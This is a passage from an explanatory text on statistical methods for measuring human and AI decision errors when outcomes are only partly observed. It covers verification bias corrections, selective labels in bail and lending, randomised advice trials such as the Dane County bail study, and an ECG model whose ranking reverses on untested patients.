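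Multiple imputation fills in the missing diagnoses many times. Researchers use the verified patients to fit a model that predicts disease from the test result and other recorded features. They use the model to estimate each unverified patient's probability of disease, then draw a diagnosis at random according to that probability. A patient with a probability of 12% will be labelled diseased in about 12% of the completed datasets. The researchers calculate sensitivity in each dataset and average the results. The confidence interval reflects both the uncertainty within each dataset and the variation between them.

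This approach can include many features at once, and most statistical software can do it. It can also produce an estimate for a group with no verified cases, which is convenient, but that estimate depends on the assumption that patterns in the other groups carry over.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) is a tutorial in the statistical language R that compares several methods. It uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 had angiography to confirm the result. Of the 44 verified patients with a negative scan, 5 had the disease.

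| Method | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% (95–100%) | 14.4% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% (68–93%) | 59.2% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% (67–94%) | 58.7% |
| Model in which verification may depend on the disease | 71.2% (62–80%) | 64.4% |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval and is probably the furthest from the truth. The two middle methods give similar estimates, but both assume that whether a case was checked depends only on what was recorded, so their agreement is no evidence that the assumption is true.

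The last model drops that assumption, but its result is hard to believe. The published predictive values imply that, among patients with a positive scan, doctors sent 21% of the diseased and 47% of the healthy for angiography. Doctors would normally send a larger share of the diseased. The data also can't show which happened, because a table of two scan results by three outcomes (diseased, healthy or unverified) supplies five independent numbers and the model has six unknowns. Alonzo notes that such models require several tests or additional patient features. When Arifin and Yusof add the patient's age group, the estimated sensitivity is still 71%, but the interval widens to 51–89%.

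Bayesian correction starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the verified cases. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, describes a simple version of the Begg and Greenes correction whose prior treats every share of diseased patients from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The estimated share then stays above zero even when no verified case has the disease. If none of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found disease, the method would estimate that 2.4% of patients with normal scans have it, which gives a sensitivity of about 88% instead of 100%. The interval for sensitivity would extend down to about 66%.

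But with so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A researcher who expected about one patient in 200 with a normal scan to have the disease could choose a prior that gives a sensitivity of 98% from the same 40 biopsies. Anyone reporting a Bayesian estimate should show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

Bayesian methods can also allow for errors in the reference standard. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* applies such a method to a tuberculosis screening study of 9,817 people, in which a radiologist and a computer program each assessed chest X-rays. The program's estimated sensitivity was 87.7% if missing results depended only on recorded information and 87.8% if they could also depend on unrecorded information. The radiologist's estimates were 86.1% and 85.3%. Allowing for unrecorded information therefore changed the estimates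 little, but the researchers modelled only one form of this dependence, and another could have changed them more.

### Varying the assumption

Researchers can ask how wrong the first condition would have to be to change their conclusion, instead of choosing one model. Alonzo describes a method by Zhou that uses the ratio of diseased patients' chance of verification to that of healthy patients with the same test result. A ratio of 1 gives the Begg and Greenes estimate.

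In the example of 500 patients, suppose this ratio is 1 among patients with abnormal scans and 2 among those with normal scans, so that in the normal-scan group diseased patients were twice as likely as healthy ones to have a biopsy. The estimated number of diseased patients with normal scans falls from 50 to 27, and the scan's sensitivity rises from 57% to 71%. If the ratio for normal scans is 5 instead, the sensitivity is 86%. In the French breast study, the follow-up results imply that doctors examined tissue from 95% of the cancers with negative needle tests and 15% of the harmless tumours, a ratio of about 6. A ratio that large is plausible when doctors have other good evidence about who is ill.

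Researchers can also calculate every combination of sensitivity and specificity that the data allow. Kosinski and Barnhart call this set the "test ignorance region". In the chest pain study of 487 patients, 30 patients with a positive ultrasound and 379 with a negative one had no angiography. Depending on how many of these unverified patients had heart disease, the test's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

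That range is wide, but it excludes the uncorrected combination of 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity. Sensitivity could be 74% only if nearly all of the 379 unverified patients with a negative test were healthy, and specificity would then be at least 91%.

### When nobody checked an unflagged case

*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* uses the term "extreme verification bias" for studies in which no patient who is negative on both tests is verified. Sensitivity can't be estimated from such data alone, and neither can the omission error rate if we treat the AI and the person as the two tests.

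In the 10,000-case example, the hospital that confirmed every case flagged by staff or the AI knows about 20 problems that the AI missed and staff caught. It knows nothing about the 8,495 unflagged cases. If h is the share of those cases that contain a problem, then:

omission error rate = 8,495h / (8,495h + 20)

| Share of unflagged cases with a problem | Omission errors | Omission error rate | Problems missed by staff and AI together |
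|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 8.5 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.35% (the true share) | 30 | 60% | 10% |
| 1% | 85 | 81% | 19% |
| 100% | 8,495 | 99.8% | 95% |

Without outside information, the omission error rate could be anything from 0% to 99.8%. Even the narrower range of 0.1% to 1%, which many people would consider low throughout, gives an omission error rate between 30% and 81%.

Some comparisons are still possible without knowing how many problems are hidden. Staff acted on 450 problems and the AI flagged 450, so their sensitivities are equal, because both counts are divided by the same total number of problems.

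Researchers need evidence from elsewhere to narrow the range. Arifin and Yusof mention a Bayesian method that uses prior knowledge of how common the disease is. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) instead uses prior information about the sensitivities of the two tests.

A rough version of the second approach needs only arithmetic. Suppose laboratory studies put the AI's sensitivity between 85% and 95%. Since it flagged 450 real problems, it must have missed between 24 and 79 others. Staff caught 20 of those, which leaves 4 to 59 omission errors and a rate between 16% and 75%. This calculation assumes the AI is as sensitive in the hospital as in the laboratory, which may be optimistic.

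### Giving a range to someone who needs one number

A safety analyst may want a single human error probability to put into a risk calculation. The hospital should first give the range and the assumption behind it, such as "30% to 81%, if between 0.1% and 1% of unflagged cases contain a problem. Nobody has checked any of the unflagged cases." It shouldn't offer the midpoint of 55% on its own, because a reader would mistake it for a measurement.

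If the calculation can accept only one value, the choice depends on the calculation's purpose. An analyst who has to show that a system is safe should use the upper end, 81%, and state the assumptions behind it. An analyst who wants the most likely level of risk could weight each hidden rate by its plausibility and average the resulting risks. Both analysts should repeat the calculation at the lower end to see whether the decision would change.

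The AI's sensitivity must be calculated under the same assumption as the omission error rate. If 1% of unflagged cases contain a problem, the AI's sensitivity is 81%, not the 96% that the hospital would calculate from confirmed cases. An analyst who combined the 96% with an omission error rate of 81% would conclude that staff and the AI together miss about 8% of problems. Using the 81% sensitivity instead gives 19%.

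Working backwards from the decision is often more useful. If the hospital is willing to use the AI as long as staff and the AI together miss no more than 10% of problems, it can tolerate about 30 omission errors, or 0.35% of unflagged cases. The analyst then needs to know only whether the true share is above 0.35%. By the rule of three, finding no problems in a random check of about 850 unflagged cases would be just enough to show that it is not.

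## When the decision determines whether the truth can be seen

In the hospital example, someone could have tested the 8,495 unflagged patients on whom staff did not act. Some decisions make such testing impossible. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether he would have committed a crime if released. If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant can neither repay it nor default. Checking a random sample of these cases afterwards would not help, because there is no outcome to find. The bank could learn whether such applicants would repay only by granting some of the loans it wanted to refuse, and few courts would release defendants they considered dangerous for a study.

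Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label here is an outcome, and labels are selective when the decisions that researchers want to judge also determine which outcomes they can observe. The problem is closely related to verification bias, because in both, the cases with a known truth are unrepresentative. But a test could in principle show whether an untested patient has a tumour, whereas a detained defendant's outcome is missing because the defendant was never released.

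Researchers therefore have to define the true state of a case as what would have happened if the decision-maker had not acted. In court, the true state is whether the defendant would commit a crime if released, so detaining someone who would not is an error.

The hidden errors are also different. A hospital that tests only the patients on whom staff act can't see the problems it missed. In court, acting hides the outcome, so nobody sees the needless detentions:

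| AI advice | Judge | Would reoffend if released | Would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Detains | Hidden | Hidden (commission error) |
| Detain | Releases | Visible (wrong override) | Visible |
| Release | Detains | Hidden | Hidden (unaided false alarm) |
| Release | Releases | Visible (omission error) | Visible |

A court can therefore count its omission errors but can't calculate the omission error rate, because the denominator includes would-be offenders whom the judge detained although the AI recommended release.

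D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same gap from his time as a consultant to a company exploring AI for small loans. The company had repayment records for the disputed loans when the AI was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes could also mislead regulators, for instance when assessing whether a system is accurate enough under the EU's AI Act.

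### Randomising who sees the advice

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use an experiment to work around the missing outcomes. Researchers show the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest, and a person makes the final decision in every case. The experiment can show the difference between the number of errors people make with the advice and without it, but not either number itself.

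The invented hospital shows how this works. Suppose it runs a confirming test only when staff act. Staff with the AI find 450 problems in 10,000 cases, and staff without it find 400 in another 10,000. If the hospital assigned the cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of problems. Call that number N:

- missed with AI = N − 450
- missed without AI = N − 400
- difference = (N − 450) − (N − 400) = −50

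N cancels out. If staff find 50 more problems with the AI, they miss 50 fewer, whatever the total is. The next table repeats the calculation for three possible totals:

| True problems in each group | Missed without AI | Missed with AI | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 50 | 80% | 90% |
| 600 | 200 | 150 | 67% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 550 | 40% | 45% |

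The hospital can't tell which row is correct. It knows that staff with the AI catch 12.5% more problems and miss 50 fewer, but it doesn't know whether their sensitivity is 90% or 45%.

If the hospital also checks the flags that staff dismissed, it should count in this comparison only the problems found because staff acted, not the 20 whose flags they dismissed.

The hospital can also look separately at the cases the AI didn't flag, if it runs the software for both groups and hides the output from one. Suppose staff who see the AI's output find 20 problems among these cases and staff who don't see it find 35. The lack of a flag then led staff to miss 15 more problems, which count as omission errors. For someone studying automation bias, this may be the most useful number, and the hospital can estimate it without checking any of the cases staff left alone. It still won't know how many omission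 errors staff made in total.

In court, the same subtraction applies to the defendants who would stay out of trouble. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without:

| | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 530 | −30 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 | +50 |

The first row shows 20 fewer wrong releases. Both groups should contain the same number of harmless defendants, so if the judge released 30 fewer of them, the judge needlessly detained 30 more. The advice therefore added 10 errors overall.

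Whether the advice is still worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a wrong release a weight of 1 and let the reader choose the weight of a needless detention. Here the advice does more good than harm if a needless detention is less than two-thirds as bad as a wrong release, because 30 × 2/3 = 20. D'Amour points out that the comparison needs only two familiar figures from each group. For a lender, these are the share of applications it approved and the share of all applications that it approved and that ended in default.

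### What the experiment assumes

Random assignment makes the number of true problems equal only on average. In the hospital example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 106 fewer missed problems to 6 more, even with 10,000 cases in each group. Other randomised comparisons, such as the MASAI trial, also need large numbers.

The advice must also affect outcomes only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of a judge who tells a defendant what the AI predicted. If the defendant then behaves differently, the two groups no longer contain the same number of people who would reoffend if released. In a hospital, this assumption would fail if an alert led a nurse to watch a patient more closely and prevent the problem without changing the doctor's recorded decision.

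Finally, advice in one case must not change decisions in another. A judge who learns from the AI what to look for may apply the lesson in cases where the advice is hidden, which would make the measured effect too small.

Unlike the Begg and Greenes correction, the method doesn't require researchers to know why people decide as they do. It still works if a judge relies on a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument, because random assignment should balance such things between the groups. But the AI doesn't decide alone in any group of the experiment, so a comparison between the AI and a person usually gives only a range of possible values.

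### Bail hearings in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a promise that needs no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

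Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with two years of follow-up. The commissioner received the recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases:

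| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

Commissioners agreed with the tool's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see it (standard error 2.0), but they were no harsher or more lenient overall. In most of the remaining disagreements, the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond.

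The recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, needless cash bail or wrongly granted signature bonds, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates "relatively precise", but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests a margin of about 7 percentage points either way for new crimes, before adjusting for defendants' characteristics. The tool could therefore have prevented or caused a few errors per hundred cases without the study detecting it. The researchers present these results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings.

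They also estimated that the tool on its own would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did, as would the language model Llama 3 when given the same information. The method gave only a range for each difference, but the commissioners' rate was lower across the whole range.

One of the assumptions is questionable. Griffin and colleagues report that defence lawyers also saw the recommendation, so some defendants may have heard about it. That would matter only if it changed the defendants' behaviour.

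The full trial also found little effect on new criminal activity. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the recommendation and 58% when they did not. But across all scores, 28% of people in the group with recommendations went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, and the difference was not significant.

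Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The tool may not have distinguished risky defendants from safe ones very well, and cash bail may not have deterred many people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave badly after one bail decision but not after another.

If that estimate is right, a "correct" decision may not prevent a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, but they acknowledge that some people pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. Judging a decision by what would happen under both options requires stronger assumptions, because researchers never see both outcomes for the same person.

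### Testing decisions that rest on unrecorded information

Without a randomised experiment, researchers must rely on the outcomes that past decisions revealed. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how misleading these outcomes can be, using AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). The models look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Some forms leave clear marks on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal one. Confirming the diagnosis requires an invasive examination called catheterisation, which only some patients have.

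Doctors choose those patients using symptoms and blood tests as well as the ECG. A patient with a normal ECG is therefore likely to have the examination only if something else looks worrying. In the invented example below, 100 patients in each group have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show, and another 300 in the abnormal group have a form that it can. Doctors examine 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among those with a normal ECG, they examine 90% of patients with the disease but only 5% of the others:

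| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 have the disease (10%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Examined | 90 of 135 (67%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Not examined | 10 of 865 (1%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

An AI trained on the examined patients would learn that a normal ECG indicates a higher risk than an abnormal one, although the opposite is true for everyone else.

Schubert and colleagues found this kind of reversal in records from an American emergency department. They trained three models on catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance as the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models achieved 0.74 to 0.77 on catheterised patients.

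The researchers then tried the models on 65,854 visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They had no diagnosis to check against, so they used major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days instead. The scores fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, which means patients the models rated as safer tended to have more events.

To find out whether hidden forms of the disease were responsible, they trained further models on Chinese patients who had all had angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries, and applied them to the same untested American patients:

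| What the model learned to detect | Score among untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attacks from a blocked artery | 0.71 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.52 |
| Unstable angina | 0.31 |

The event rate was 34.3% in the 10% of patients with the lowest unstable angina scores and 5.7% in the 10% with the highest. This difference supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove that it explains the whole reversal. A patient can have a cardiovascular event without having had a missed acute coronary syndrome, and doctors may have spared some very frail patients an invasive examination.

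Schubert and colleagues also used simulations to test a statistical correction for unchecked cases, which weights the tested patients by their chance of being tested. The correction did not prevent the reversal when the researchers calculated that chance from the ECG alone. It worked when they used the true chance, which also depended on information the model was not given. Researchers know the true chance in a simulation, but a hospital would need records of what its doctors noticed to calculate it.

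The study scored models, not doctors using them. But a hospital that checked such a model only on catheterised patients would have good reason to tell its doctors to trust it. If a doctor then sent a patient with heart disease home because of a low score, the hospital would have no catheterisation result to reveal the omission error.

### Agreement among experts as a substitute

Some researchers use expert judgement to fill in the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose this for child abuse hotlines, where workers decide which calls to investigate. If every worker dismisses a certain kind of call, no investigation reveals what was happening in those homes, and reweighting the investigated calls cannot recover that information. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the workers' shared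 decision as the truth in such cases and using observed outcomes elsewhere.

Normally only one worker handles each call, so the researchers have to infer whether others would agree. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then check whose past decisions influenced each prediction. They infer agreement when the model is confident and its prediction was influenced by the decisions of many workers rather than one or two.

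De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that experts may agree because they share mistakes or prejudices, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest comparing how the experts treat different demographic groups, but they don't regard this check as conclusive.

The objection is even stronger when the purpose is to find human errors. A mistake that every worker makes would count as correct, and if one worker avoided it, that worker would appear wrong. If all the workers had seen the same AI advice, they might agree only because the advice was persuasive.

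### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the opposite approach uses cases on which people disagree. Some judges release far more defendants than others, so outcomes can be observed for defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference in a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with a strict judge using a lenient judge's cases.

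Suppose a court assigns 1,000 similar defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 950, of whom 190 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 reoffend. Researchers use the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 950 by risk and remove the riskiest 250. They know whether each of the remaining 700 reoffended. If only 90 did, the algorithm outperformed the strict judge with the same number of releases.

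A very lenient judge's decisions can also help to estimate the strict judge's actual error rates, which randomising the advice can't do by itself. Between 190 and 240 of the lenient judge's defendants would reoffend if released, with the upper figure assuming that all 50 of those detained would do so. The strict judge's group should contain a similar number of would-be reoffenders. The strict judge released 105 of them, and so missed between 44% and 55% and needlessly detained between 165 and 215 people.

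These figures depend on the court assigning cases at random, or nearly so. If the lenient judge handles mostly minor offences, the two groups aren't comparable. The judges may also differ in ways other than leniency. A judge who orders drug tests or close supervision may reduce reoffending among the people released, and researchers could mistake this for skill in choosing whom to release.

The range also widens quickly as the most lenient judge detains more people. If that judge had released 800 people instead of 950, and 160 of them had reoffended, the number of defendants who would reoffend if released could be anywhere from 160 to 360. And if every judge detains everyone facing a particular charge, comparing judges can't show what those defendants would have done if released.
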